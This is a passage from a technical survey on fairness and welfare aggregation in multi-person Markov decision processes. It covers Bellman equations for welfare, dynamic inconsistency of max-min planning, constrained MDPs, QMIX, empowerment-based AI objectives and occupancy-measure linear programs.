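Utilities can depend on anything in the current state, including preferences that the planner's earlier choices have changed. Kulkarni and Neth study this case. In their social choice MDP, the actions are alternatives from a finite set, and the states are profiles, which give each member of a group a utility function over that set. Choosing an alternative gives people utility now and affects which profile comes next.

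David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia had already studied a model of this kind, in which people only rank the alternatives, and had placed axioms on the policy. Kulkarni and Neth use numerical utilities and place axioms on the reward $R(U,x)$ of choosing alternative $x$ in profile $U$. Within each profile, this reward ranks the alternatives, and the ranking must satisfy four axioms:

- **Pareto.** If everyone gets more utility from $x$ than from $y$, then $x$ ranks higher.
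- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on people's utilities from those two.
- **Invariance.** The ranking stays the same if the planner multiplies everyone's utilities by the same positive number, or adds a constant to any one person's utilities.
- **Anonymity.** The ranking stays the same if people swap utility functions.

By a theorem that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers published in 1977, only the ranking by the sum of utilities satisfies these axioms. Kulkarni and Neth conclude that the reward must have the form

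$$R(U,x) = f\left(\sum_i U_i(x)\right)$$

for some strictly increasing function $f$. This conclusion is slightly too strong. The axioms only constrain how the reward ranks alternatives within a profile, so $f$ could differ from one profile to another. If the reward equals the sum in one profile and twice the sum in another, it still satisfies all four axioms, but a sum of 5 earns 5 in the first profile and 10 in the second.

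To get from rewards to policies, Kulkarni and Neth assume that the value function satisfies the Bellman equation. By the theorem mentioned earlier, the value must then be an expected discounted sum of rewards. To see why, substitute the equation into itself $k$ times. The value then equals the expected discounted reward from the first $k$ steps plus $\gamma^k$ times the expected value of the state reached after them. Since there are finitely many states, the values are bounded and the last term vanishes as $k$ grows. (The sum in their theorem starts at $t = 1$, but it must start at $t = 0$ to match their Bellman equation.)

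Kulkarni and Neth prove that if the four social axioms and the Bellman equation both hold, then the optimal policies are those that maximize the expected discounted sum of $f$ applied to the group's total utility. The axioms do not imply the Bellman equation, because they concern neither time nor chance. A planner could accept all four and still rank policies by their worst step.

Such policies can violate the Pareto principle at a single step. Suppose everyone gets 2 today from $x$ and 1 from $y$. Choosing $x$ leads to a profile in which nobody gets anything again, while choosing $y$ leads to one in which everyone gets 10 at every later step. With a discount factor of 1/2, each person's total is 2 under $x$ and 11 under $y$, so the best policy chooses $y$ even though everyone gets more from $x$ today.

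Parkes and Procaccia hold that an organization should never choose an option when all its members prefer another. Kulkarni and Neth reply that this principle is not compelling when the aim is long-run welfare. Their reply is convincing if utility measures how well people fare at each step. It is weaker if utility rises only because people's preferences change, since the planner could then raise welfare by making people easier to satisfy.

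### The same ranking at each step, different plans

Every increasing $f$ ranks the alternatives within a step the same way, but different $f$ can favour different plans. The table compares two-step plans without discounting. The first two rows give only the group's total utility at each step, and the last two give the utilities of two people.

| Uneven plan | Even plan | Reward at each step | Uneven plan's value | Even plan's value |
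|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 16 | 5, then 5 | sum | **16** | 10 |
| 0, then 16 | 5, then 5 | square root of the sum | 4 | **4.47** |
| (1, 1), then (9, 9) | (4, 4), then (4, 4) | geometric mean | **10** | 8 |
| (1, 1), then (9, 9) | (4, 4), then (4, 4) | sum of logarithms | 4.39 | **5.55** |

The sum and its square root both satisfy Kulkarni and Neth's axioms, but they rank different plans higher. The two forms of Nash welfare also rank different plans higher. Inequality between the two people doesn't explain the Nash result, because they are equally well off at every step. The logarithmic form ranks the steadier plan higher, although each person's total is 8 under that plan and 10 under the other.

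The function $f$ also determines the planner's attitude to risk within a step, just as the sum of logarithms led a planner to reject the earlier gamble that everyone would accept. A planner who uses the square root to spread utility evenly over time therefore also becomes more cautious about risk.

In a process that never ends, multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes no decisions. Adding $b$ to every reward adds $b/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy. If the planner's choices affect when the process ends, adding a constant can change decisions, because a positive constant favours policies that make the process last longer.

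The invariance axiom also treats a constant added to someone's utilities as irrelevant, which holds within one step but can fail over several. If person 1's utility rises by 9 at every step in the first comparison, the group totals become 9 and 25 for the uneven plan, and 14 and 14 for the even one. The sum of square roots is now higher for the uneven plan, at 8 against 7.48. With a plain sum, the ranking of plans stays the same if the constant is the same in every profile. If the constant applies in only some profiles, those profiles become more attractive and the best policy may change. Long-run planning therefore requires comparisons of utility levels between profiles, which the axiom does not provide.

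Choosing a $W$ that satisfies $W(x,\dots,x) = x$, as the geometric mean does and the sum of logarithms doesn't, limits the arbitrariness. With such a $W$, when everyone is always equally well off and shares the planner's discount factor, the planner ranks policies by each person's expected discounted total. This seems the better default unless the planner has a separate reason to prefer steady welfare over time.

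### No compensation for earlier losses

SEC's other drawback, that later steps cannot make up for an earlier loss, remains under every choice of $W$. The optimal policy can depend on the current state alone, so it treats two histories that end in the same state the same way, and the gap between people can keep growing.

Suppose a planner faces the same choice every day, between utilities of (10, 2) and (1, 10) for two people. Max-min welfare is 2 for the first option and 1 for the second, so under SEC the planner always chooses the first. After ten days the totals are (100, 20). Alternating between the options would have given (55, 60), so the lower total would have been 55 instead of 20. SEC computes welfare from each day's utilities alone, so person 2's growing deficit never affects the choice.

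But promises of compensation have problems too. In another simulation by Hall and colleagues, a controller divides grid energy among households with batteries. It plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. When max-min welfare was applied to each household's total over the planning period, one plan gave a household no grid energy in the first few steps and made up for it later. Because the controller replans before the later steps arrive, that household might never get any. SEC does not rely on such promises. Existing theory for this type of controller also applies to SEC, and shows that if every plan must end at the best steady state, the long-run average social cost is no higher than the cost of staying there.

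SEC allows some compensation when an earlier loss still affects people's utility. In the same simulation, discomfort builds up as households postpone their electricity use, and the state includes this discomfort. The controller then has a reason to help those who have waited, but only because they are worse off now. Another approach rewards changes in cumulative welfare, which requires the state to include everyone's running total.

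### Value mixing in multi-agent learning

Some algorithms for teams of learning agents combine the agents' values with a nonlinear function and still use a Bellman update, which may seem to show that welfare can be computed recursively from people's value functions. The best-known example is QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues tested on combat tasks in the video game StarCraft II (*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

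In QMIX, each agent $i$ has a function $Q_i$ that scores its own actions, and a neural network combines the scores into a value $Q_{tot}$ for the team's joint action. The network's weights are non-negative, so $Q_{tot}$ never falls when one agent's score rises. The agents can therefore maximize $Q_{tot}$ by each choosing their own highest-scoring action, without searching over all joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents.

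The agents share a single reward $r$, and the training target is $r + \gamma \max Q_{tot}$, so the objective is already a single number before mixing. Rashid and colleagues point out that in the simpler method, which sums the agents' individual functions, those functions are not strictly value functions because none of them estimates an expected return. A planner maximizing stepwise welfare can set $r = W(\mathbf{r}(s,a))$ and leave the rest of QMIX unchanged. Putting $W$ into the mixing network would restrict the values the network can represent but would not change the objective.

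QMIX's convergence problems come from this restriction. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) analyses an idealized version in which all agents see the full state. The task is then an ordinary MDP whose actions are joint actions, and its Bellman equation holds. However, after each Bellman update, QMIX replaces the result with the closest function that its network can represent, and the combined operation is not a contraction. For example, if two agents each choose between two actions and earn 1 when their choices match and 0 otherwise, two different functions tie as the closest fit to the rewards.

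The approximation can also select the wrong action. In a game with three actions per agent, the team earns 8 if both agents choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX estimates the value of the best joint action as −12 and selects one worth 0. Rashid and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to errors on inferior joint actions and by learning a second value function without the restriction. They prove that the idealized version of this method finds an optimal policy.

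### Rewards built from people's own prospects

A reward can also look like stepwise welfare while depending on the policy that the planner is trying to compute. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective for an AI system, which they call the robot, that increases people's ability to reach their goals. For each person $h$ and possible goal $g$, let $V_h(s,g)$ be the probability, discounted for delay, that the person reaches the goal from state $s$. The robot's reward is

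$$U(s) = -\left(\sum_h X_h(s)^{-\xi}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad X_h(s) = \sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

If a person can reach any of four goals with certainty and without delay, $X_h$ is 4. The exponent $\xi > 0$ makes the robot averse to inequality between people, and $\eta > 1$ discourages it from trading people's power at one time for power at another. The robot's value function has the usual form, $V(s) = U(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$.

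For a fixed policy, this is a valid Bellman equation. But people's chances of reaching their goals depend on what the robot will do later, so changing the policy changes the reward. The usual guarantees for the optimality equation therefore do not apply.

If no state can recur, Heitzig and Potham's equations have a unique solution, which the robot can compute by working backwards from the final states. Even this solution may not be the best policy, because the robot counts only the value of the next state when it compares actions, although its choice also affects people's prospects, and therefore the reward, in the present state.

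A small example with one person and no discounting shows the effect. It uses $\xi = 1$ and $\eta = 1.1$, as in Heitzig and Potham's experiment. The reward is −1 when the person can reach one goal and about −0.22 when the person can reach four. Branch A leads to a state in which one outcome is certain, and then the process ends. Branch B leads to a state in which the person chooses among four outcomes, and then to one more state in which the chosen outcome is certain.

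| Branch | Reward in the present state | Value of the next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | **−1** | −2 |
| B | −0.22 | −1.22 | **−1.44** |

The robot favours A because the next state has a higher value. But if the robot is certain to take B, the person can already reach four goals in the present state, and the total is higher.

When states can recur, Heitzig and Potham prove uniqueness only for a robot that ignores values and acts at random, since its policy is then fixed. For other robots the update is not a contraction, and the two conjecture that numerical methods can single out one main solution. In practice, a robot in a small grid world still learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a person in all five training runs. The grid world had only one person, so the experiment did not test how the objective balances several people's interests.

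The general problem, in which the policy in use changes the reward or the transition probabilities, is called performative reinforcement learning. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one approach, which is to retrain repeatedly. The planner treats the environment under the current policy as fixed, finds the best policy for it, puts that policy into use and repeats the process. Each round is an ordinary problem with a valid Bellman equation. If the environment responds smoothly to the policy and the objective includes a suitable regularizing term, the process converges to a stable policy, one that is optimal in the environment it produces.

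A stable policy can still be worse than another policy when each is evaluated in the environment it produces. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to close this gap. In the example above, A is stable, but B is better. If the present reward is held fixed at either level, the planner compares only −1 with −1.22 and chooses A.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised objective from axioms about people, time and chance, and assume that states never recur. With $P(s)$ for people's combined power in state $s$, the robot tries to keep the following quantity low:

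$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_t \gamma^t\, 2^{-\eta P(s_t)}\right)^{\rho}\right].$$

Here $\eta$ sets the aversion to uneven power over time, and $\rho$ separately adjusts for uncertainty. The objective satisfies a Bellman equation only when $\rho = 1$, because any other exponent applies a nonlinear function to the sum over time. To keep the recursion, the designer has to give up this separate control over risk, as with the choice of $f$ earlier.

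Heitzig and Potham combine across people first and then over time, partly because this order produces a reward that reinforcement learning can use. They also consider computing each person's lifetime power first and then combining the results across people. They say that combining across people first is more common in the economics of growth and climate change, while philosophers of welfare more often start with whole lives.

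## Welfare of expected totals: how the recursion fails

Under the welfare of expected totals (CES), a planner who starts in state $s_0$ looks for

$$\max_\pi\; W\big(V_1^\pi(s_0), \dots, V_n^\pi(s_0)\big).$$

The best policy is hard to find because the welfare numbers do not obey a Bellman equation, although each person's value function does.

### The line that fails

Suppose person 1 receives 1 today, person 2 receives 1 tomorrow, and then the process ends. Nothing is random or discounted, and there are no choices to make. Each person's total is 1, so max-min welfare is 1. A Bellman equation for welfare would add today's welfare, $\min(1,0) = 0$, to the welfare from tomorrow on, $\min(0,1) = 0$, and return 0.

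The derivation for one person began by splitting the total into today's reward and the rest. That split still holds for each person, so $\mathbf{V}(s_0) = \mathbf{r} + \gamma \mathbf{V}(s_1)$. To turn it into an equation for welfare, the planner would also need

$$W\big(\mathbf{r} + \gamma \mathbf{V}(s_1)\big) = W(\mathbf{r}) + \gamma\, W\big(\mathbf{V}(s_1)\big),$$

and here the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. If tomorrow's state is random, the second line of the derivation fails as well, because the welfare of an average generally differs from the average welfare.

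No function of today's utilities and max-min welfare from tomorrow on can always give the right welfare from today, because tomorrow's welfare doesn't show which person will gain. Suppose that person 1 receives tomorrow's unit instead of person 2. Today's utilities are still (1, 0) and welfare from tomorrow on is still 0, but the totals are now (2, 0), so welfare from today is 0 instead of 1.

The error matters once the planner has a choice. Suppose person 1 receives 1 today, person 2 receives 0, and the planner can choose between (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) tomorrow. The second option is better if only tomorrow's utilities count, because its minimum is 0.4 instead of 0. But the first option is better over both days, because the totals are (1, 1) under the first and (1.4, 0.4) under the second. An algorithm that works backwards settles tomorrow's choice first, so it picks the second option and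 ends up with a welfare of 0.4 when 1 was available.

### Two arms and a fair coin

Cousins and colleagues use three small problems, all with two people and max-min welfare, to show what else goes wrong. The simplest is a two-armed bandit, a problem with a single state in which the planner chooses one of two actions, or "arms", at every step. Arm 1 pays (1, 0) and arm 2 pays (0, 1). A stationary policy that chooses arm 1 with probability $p$ has the value vector

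$$\left(\frac{p}{1-\gamma},\; \frac{1-p}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The smaller entry is largest at $p = 1/2$, so the best stationary policy is to flip a fair coin at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this policy gives each person an expected total of 5. Always using one arm gives one person 10 and the other nothing. Unlike an ordinary MDP, this problem has no optimal policy that is both deterministic and stationary.

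Policy iteration fails too. The natural version for welfare computes the value vector of the current policy, $\mathbf{V}^{\text{old}}$, and then picks the probability $q$ of arm 1 that maximizes $W(\mathbb{E}_q[\mathbf{r}] + \gamma \mathbf{V}^{\text{old}})$. Start with a policy that always uses arm 1, at $\gamma = 0.9$. Its value vector is (10, 0), so the planner compares

$$\big(q + 9,\; (1-q) + 0\big).$$

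Person 2 has less for every $q$, so the best choice is $q = 0$, which appears to give a welfare of 1. The new policy always uses arm 2, and its value vector is (0, 10). The planner now compares the vectors $(q,\, 10 - q)$, chooses $q = 1$, and returns to the policy it started with. The true welfare of both policies is 0.

Cousins and colleagues report that this oscillation occurs from either arm whenever $\gamma \ge 1/2$, and that the method converges for smaller $\gamma$. The reason is visible in the general update. From a current probability $p$, the planner moves to

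$$q - \tfrac12 = -\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(p - \tfrac12\right),$$

or to the nearest end of the range if this $q$ is below 0 or above 1. Each round reverses the bias of the coin and multiplies its size by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 1/3$ the factor is 1/2, and the probabilities run 1, 0.25, 0.625, 0.4375 and so on towards 1/2. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is 9, so even a nearly fair coin is no use as a starting point: the probabilities run 0.51, 0.41, 1, 0, 1. The fair coin is a fixed point of the update, but the planner reaches it only by starting there.

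The update finds the best change for one step, assuming the old policy then resumes, but policy iteration makes that change permanent. With a single reward this is safe, because a change that helps for one step also helps when the planner keeps it. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, note that this improvement is not guaranteed when a plan that is best today may not be best later.

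When $\gamma \ge 1/2$, the planner needs a coin only because the policy has to be stationary. Without that restriction, a deterministic plan can give both people the same total, because each day is worth no more than all the later days together. At $\gamma = 1/2$, using arm 1 on the first day and arm 2 on every later day gives (1, 1), the same as the coin. At $\gamma = 0.9$, using arm 1 for six days, arm 2 for five and arm 1 on the twelfth brings person 1 to within 0.001 of 5, and later days can supply the rest. When $\gamma < 1/2$, whoever gets the first day ends up with more. At $\gamma = 1/3$, the best deterministic plan gives (1, 0.5), while the coin gives 0.75 each.

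Varying the plan over time works only if the planner gets to choose again. Feinstein and colleagues describe a single irreversible choice between two paths. Each path imposes a cost of 1 per step on a different one of two people, forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, every deterministic plan has expected costs of (9, 0) or (0, 9), and only randomization can produce (4.5, 4.5). Stationary randomized policies, however, are always enough for a given starting state, according to a lemma that Cousins and colleagues cite.

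Randomized policies also complicate the theory of learning. Standard guarantees bound the number of mistaken actions an agent takes or the total loss from them. If the best policy is to flip a fair coin between two arms, neither arm is a mistake on any particular day, so an agent that always used arm 1 would never take a mistaken action, even though its policy is worse than the best one. Cousins and colleagues therefore judge whole policies, and they design their learning algorithm, E4, to meet that standard.

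### An arm that neither person would choose

The second problem adds a third arm that pays (2/3, 2/3). With $\gamma = 0.9$, always using it gives each person 6.67, compared with 5 from the coin. Acting alone, each person would always choose their own arm (arm 1 for person 1, arm 2 for person 2) and get 10. The best policy for the two together therefore shares no action with the best policy for either person alone.

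The planner therefore cannot find the best policy by solving each person's problem separately and mixing the results. Applying $W$ to the best value each person could get also fails, since $\min(10, 10) = 10$ is far above anything a single policy achieves.

Policy iteration also fails to find the compromise, the third arm. If it starts from arm 1, person 1's total from the next step on is 9 higher than person 2's, so the update picks arm 2, which helps person 2 most today. The next update returns to arm 1, and the updates never reach the third arm. A planner who starts with the third arm keeps it.

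A learning agent might not even discover that the third arm is good. Cousins and colleagues expect that if the two people took turns controlling the agent, each using a standard exploration method for their own reward, neither would try the third arm often enough.

### A head start

In the third problem, person 1 receives a head start of $\alpha$ on the first day, whatever the planner does. The process then moves to the two-armed bandit and stays there. If the planner uses arm 1 with probability $p$ from then on, the totals are

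$$\left(\alpha + \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma},\; \frac{\gamma(1-p)}{1-\gamma}\right), \qquad\text{and they are equal when}\qquad p = \frac12 - \frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma}\,\alpha.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$, this gives $p = 0.444$ and a value of 5.0 for both people. The next day the process is in the bandit. A planner who solves the problem afresh from that state has no reason to favour person 2, so the best policy is the fair coin.

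| Probability of arm 1 | Totals counted from the first day | Totals counted from arrival at the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.444 | **(5.0, 5.0)** | (4.4, 5.6) |
| 0.5 | (5.5, 4.5) | **(5.0, 5.0)** |

The two planners disagree even though they use the same welfare function, model and discount factor. A criterion is *dynamically consistent* if the plan that is best now for a later state is still best when the planner reaches that state. CES with max-min welfare is not dynamically consistent. Replanning lowers welfare from 5.0 to 4.5, as measured by this same criterion from the first day.

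The loss of 0.5 is half the head start, and this ratio holds for any discount factor as long as the planner can offset the head start fully. That requires $\alpha \le \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, a bound that equals 9 here. (The paper's bound for a randomized policy, $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$, has a sign error that makes it negative.) With a head start of 9, the first plan always uses arm 2 and gives both people 9, while replanning leaves person 2 with 4.5. Replanning can therefore lose half of the attainable welfare, even in a problem this simple.

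With the same numbers, the best policy depends on where the process started. In the bandit state, the best probability of choosing arm 1 is 0.444 if person 1 had the head start, 0.5 if nobody did, and 0.556 if person 2 did. A table that lists one action, or one set of action probabilities, for each state therefore cannot be optimal in all three cases.

Planners also cannot avoid this problem by picking the best value vector separately for each starting state. Feinstein and colleagues give an example with two states, in which the planner's action decides who bears a cost but doesn't affect how the system moves between the states. One policy always puts the cost on person 1, and another always puts it on person 2. They consider policies whose rules may change with the date but not with the past. No single policy of this kind always puts the cost on person 1 when the process starts in one state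 and always puts it on person 2 when it starts in the other.

The mobile clinic has the same problem. If the clinic spends the first day in North, the best max-min plan is to move to South for good, which gives (18, 18). But once the clinic is in South, the rest of that plan is worth (0, 30) counted from that day, a welfare of 0, while going back to North for good would give (18, 18). An operator who replans every evening therefore changes towns every day. The operator expects a welfare of 18 each evening, but the totals from the first day are (24, 14), a welfare of 14.

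### The same failure in constrained problems

Researchers studying constrained MDPs met this difficulty earlier. In a constrained MDP, the planner maximizes one expected reward while keeping other expected quantities within limits. Max-min welfare has almost this form, since the planner maximizes a number $z$ subject to $V_i^\pi(s_0) \ge z$ for every person $i$. In both problems, the constraints on the policy depend on the starting state.

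According to Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal from whatever state the process has reached. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a constrained problem can have a unique optimal policy that violates this principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through Haviv's example with numbers.

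The process must spend no more than 12.5% of its time, in expectation, in certain bad states. From the start, it has a 50% chance of entering a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$, where the planner chooses between a cautious action that earns \$10 per step and a bolder one that earns \$20 per step but leads to bad states 10% of the time. The bolder action has an expected frequency of (20% + 10%)/2 = 15% when calculated from the start, which breaks the limit, so the planner must choose the cautious action. But once the process reaches $y$, the bolder action's expected frequency is only 10%, so it is within the limit and earns twice as much.

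Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit along the way. The other region exceeds the limit by 7.5 percentage points and is as likely as $y$, so the limit after reaching $y$ must be 7.5 points lower, at 5%. The cautious action is then optimal again. A similar correction works for the head start. If a planner in the bandit adds person 1's earlier gain, worth 1/0.9 = 1.11 by then, to the totals, the planner will choose 0.444 again.

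In Haviv's example, though, the correction comes from a region that the process can no longer enter. Chong and colleagues doubt that Haviv would accept it, and they use another example to show how odd its results can be. A person wants to limit the expected time spent broke before retirement and has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. The optimal policy is to squander the winnings, because such an unlikely win hardly affects that expected time.

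Expected totals have the same weakness. If a coin toss decides which of the two people gets the head start of 1, always using the winner's arm afterwards is as good as any plan when judged before the toss, but it leaves the loser with nothing. So to keep to a CES plan, the planner may have to consider both what people have received and what they would have received if chance had gone the other way.

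Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold on every path the process might take, instead of on average. A policy then meets the limit from the start exactly when it meets it from every state it can reach. But no policy meets this standard in Haviv's example, because the process enters the region with 20% half of the time. Chong and colleagues recommend limiting only what the planner can still influence, which would exempt the unavoidable region and allow the bolder action from both states.

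Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, observe that a planner has to solve a constrained MDP again whenever the distribution of starting states changes. A policy that depends on the starting state can be optimal from every start, but the planner must solve a separate problem for each one, which is impractical when there are many. They use the solution for the old distribution to derive upper bounds on the best value under a new one. If the old policy's value under the new distribution is close to the bound, the planner can keep that policy.

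### Commitment, replanning and equilibrium

A planner whose criterion is dynamically inconsistent can commit to the first plan, replan at each state, or look for a plan that later planners will not want to change. The economist Robert Strotz described the first and third approaches in 1955. The table gives max-min welfare counted from the first day. For the head start, it assumes that a planner who replans chooses a stationary policy each time.

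| Response | Head start of 1 for person 1 | Clinic, first day in North |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | **5.0** | **18** |
| Replanning | 4.5 | 14 |
| Equilibrium | 4.5 | 14 |

Commitment is, by definition, best as judged on the first day. But the planner must then keep to the plan even when everyone can see that it is no longer optimal from the current state. Lesmana and Pun add that events may depart from what the planner expected, and that this risk grows with the length of the plan. The plan is also hard to find, since ordinary dynamic programming does not apply.

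Commitment also faces a fairness objection. In the head-start problem, a committed planner pulls person 2's arm with probability 0.556 for ever. Without discounting, person 2's expected total catches up after nine days in the bandit and then moves further ahead. Cousins and colleagues argue that keeping the original starting state indefinitely puts too much weight on the past, while resetting it at every step never corrects the head start. One compromise they mention is to follow a policy for a random number of steps, continuing each time with probability $\gamma$, and then plan again. Each person's expected undiscounted total over such an episode equals their discounted value, so the policy is fair over the period in which the planner uses it.

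Replanning needs no commitment. Each decision is optimal from the state where the planner makes it, provided the planner then follows the rest of the plan, but this usually doesn't happen. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) calls an agent "naive" if it doesn't notice this and keeps departing from its earlier plans. Lesmana and Pun set replanning aside because it generally lacks theoretical guarantees.

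The result can be much worse than the table suggests. In the plain two-armed bandit with $\gamma = 0.9$, the deterministic plan described earlier begins with six days of arm 1 and is as good as the fair coin. A planner who solves the problem again every morning and picks that plan each time uses arm 1 every day. Person 2 never gets anything, even though every plan includes later compensation for them. This is how the household in the energy simulation by Hall and colleagues could go without grid power indefinitely. The fair coin avoids this problem because its first step is already fair, so a planner who expects to replan has good reason to prefer it.

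The remaining response treats the planners at different dates as players in a game. In equilibrium, each planner takes the best available action given that later planners follow the same strategy. *Who Are I* (2021) describes equilibrium this way for a single person's successive selves, and *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise requires that no future self have an incentive to deviate.

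With a finite number of steps, the planner can compute an equilibrium backwards from the last date. At each state, the planner chooses the action or coin flip that maximizes $W(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r} + \gamma \mathbf{V}_{t+1}(s')])$, where $\mathbf{V}_{t+1}$ is the value vector that results from the later choices. The planner then records the new value vector and moves back one date. This is a recursion on value vectors instead of welfare numbers. It uses the same formula as the policy iteration that oscillated, but the later choices are already final, so $\mathbf{V}_{t+1}$ is never out of date. Lesmana and Pun turn this idea into a learning method for finite problems, backward policy iteration, and show that it ends at an equilibrium.

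In the bandit, the only stationary equilibrium is the fair coin. A planner who uses it after the head start leaves person 2 with 4.5, the same as under replanning. In the clinic, the only stationary equilibrium is to change towns every day. Whatever happens next, person 2 has the lower total when the clinic is in North and person 1 has the lower total when it is in South, so the operator always moves to the other town. Welfare is 14 counted from a day in North and 12 from a day in South, although an operator in either town could reach 18 by fixing all later choices in advance.

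An equilibrium therefore gives up welfare to get a plan that the operator will still follow after re-examining it. Lesmana and Pun think this is worthwhile when commitment is impossible or unhelpful, for instance when a learning agent acts for a person and should be able to revise its plan as its information changes. In the clinic, no new information arrives, so the operator gains nothing by keeping the plan open to revision and loses 4 units of welfare.

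## Solving for expected totals: occupancy measures and adjusted weights

A planner who can commit to a plan can often compute the best one, even though the welfare of expected totals (CES) has no Bellman equation. The planner chooses how often the policy will use each action in each state, rather than choosing actions state by state. People's expected totals are linear in these frequencies, so when $W$ is concave, finding the best frequencies is a convex optimization problem that standard methods can solve. The solution also yields a Bellman equation for a weighted sum of utilities, though the weights depend on the solution.

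### Flow constraints

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state:

$$d(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\, a_t = a\}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Most lists of non-negative numbers are not occupancy measures, because the visits to each state have to match the arrivals there. If $p(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, then

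$$\sum_a d(s,a) = p(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, d(s',a') \quad\text{for every state } s.$$

The left side counts the discounted visits to $s$. The right side counts starts in $s$ plus arrivals from the previous step, with the arrivals multiplied by $\gamma$ for the one-step delay. These equations, together with $d(s,a) \ge 0$, are the flow constraints.

Person $i$'s expected total is the sum of their rewards, each multiplied by how often it occurs:

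$$V_i = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_i(s,a).$$

The value vector is therefore linear in $d$. An equal mixture of two occupancy measures satisfies the flow constraints and gives each person the average of their two totals, so the attainable value vectors form a convex set. Averaging two policies' action probabilities in each state does not generally average their value vectors, so *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) mixes occupancy measures instead.

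For the mobile clinic, let $x$ be the expected discounted number of days in North. With a discount factor of 1/2, the days add up to 2. If the first day is in North, $x$ can take any value from 1, when the clinic moves South for good, to 2, when it never leaves. The value vector is

$$\big(18x,\; 3x + 15(2-x)\big) = (18x,\; 30 - 12x),$$

which is the straight line on which the four policies in the background section lay.

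### The programs for max-min, Nash and Gini welfare

For max-min welfare, the planner solves a linear program with one extra variable, $z$, for the lowest total:

$$\max_{d \ge 0,\; z}\; z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \ge z \;\text{ for every person } i, \text{ and the flow constraints.}$$

In the clinic, person 1's total rises with $x$ and person 2's total falls, and the two are equal at $x = 1$. The best plan is therefore to move South for good, which gives a welfare of 18.

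For Nash welfare, the constraints are the same and the objective is concave:

$$\max_{d \ge 0}\; \sum_i \log\left(\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)\right) \quad\text{subject to the flow constraints.}$$

Hall and colleagues use the geometric mean instead, which gives the same best policy. In the clinic, the planner maximizes $\log(18x) + \log(30-12x)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = 1.25$ and a value vector of (22.5, 15). Its geometric mean is 18.37, slightly above the 18.33 from alternating, the best of the four policies.

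*FairDICE* compares the Nash program to the Eisenberg–Gale program from economics. The Eisenberg–Gale program finds prices and purchases in a market by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of buyers' utilities, given a fixed supply of each good. In the Nash program, the limited resource is time, and the flow constraints determine how the planner can divide it.

Maximizing Gini welfare is also a linear program, because Gini welfare is a minimum of weighted sums. But this version needs one constraint for each way of matching the weights to people, or about 3.6 million constraints for ten people.

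Cousins and colleagues show that for any concave, Lipschitz $W$, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can be found in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and people, in $1/\varepsilon$ and in $1/(1-\gamma)$. This result does not cover Nash welfare, which is not Lipschitz. If $W$ is not concave, the flow constraints still hold, but an optimizer can stop at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

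### From frequencies back to a policy

The planner recovers a policy from the solution by dividing:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the process never reaches $s$ and the choice there has no effect on the plan. This policy has occupancy measure $d$ because, once the action probabilities are fixed, the flow constraints become linear equations for the number of visits to each state, and these have only one solution when $\gamma < 1$.

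The same step explains why stationary policies are enough for a given start. The occupancy measure of any policy, even one that uses the whole history, satisfies the flow constraints, and the formula turns that measure into a stationary policy with the same value vector. With a finite number of steps, Hall and colleagues use a separate list of frequencies for each date, so the resulting policy depends on the state and the date. The argument works because CES, unlike the welfare of realized totals, depends only on expected totals.

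Several policies can share the best value vector. In the clinic, each of these has $x = 1.25$:

- Each evening, choose North with probability 1/4.
- While in North, stay with probability 0.4. Once in South, never leave.
- Spend the second day in South and the third in North, then stay in South for good.

*FairDICE* states that strictly concave welfare makes the solution unique, but this is true only of the value vector.

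Siddique and colleagues prove that some policy with access to past rewards does at least as well as every stationary policy. The equivalence also implies that, for expected totals from a fixed start, such a policy can do no better than the best stationary randomized policy. Memory can still help an agent that replans from its current state, because the agent can then take into account who has received less so far.

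### A Bellman equation with adjusted weights

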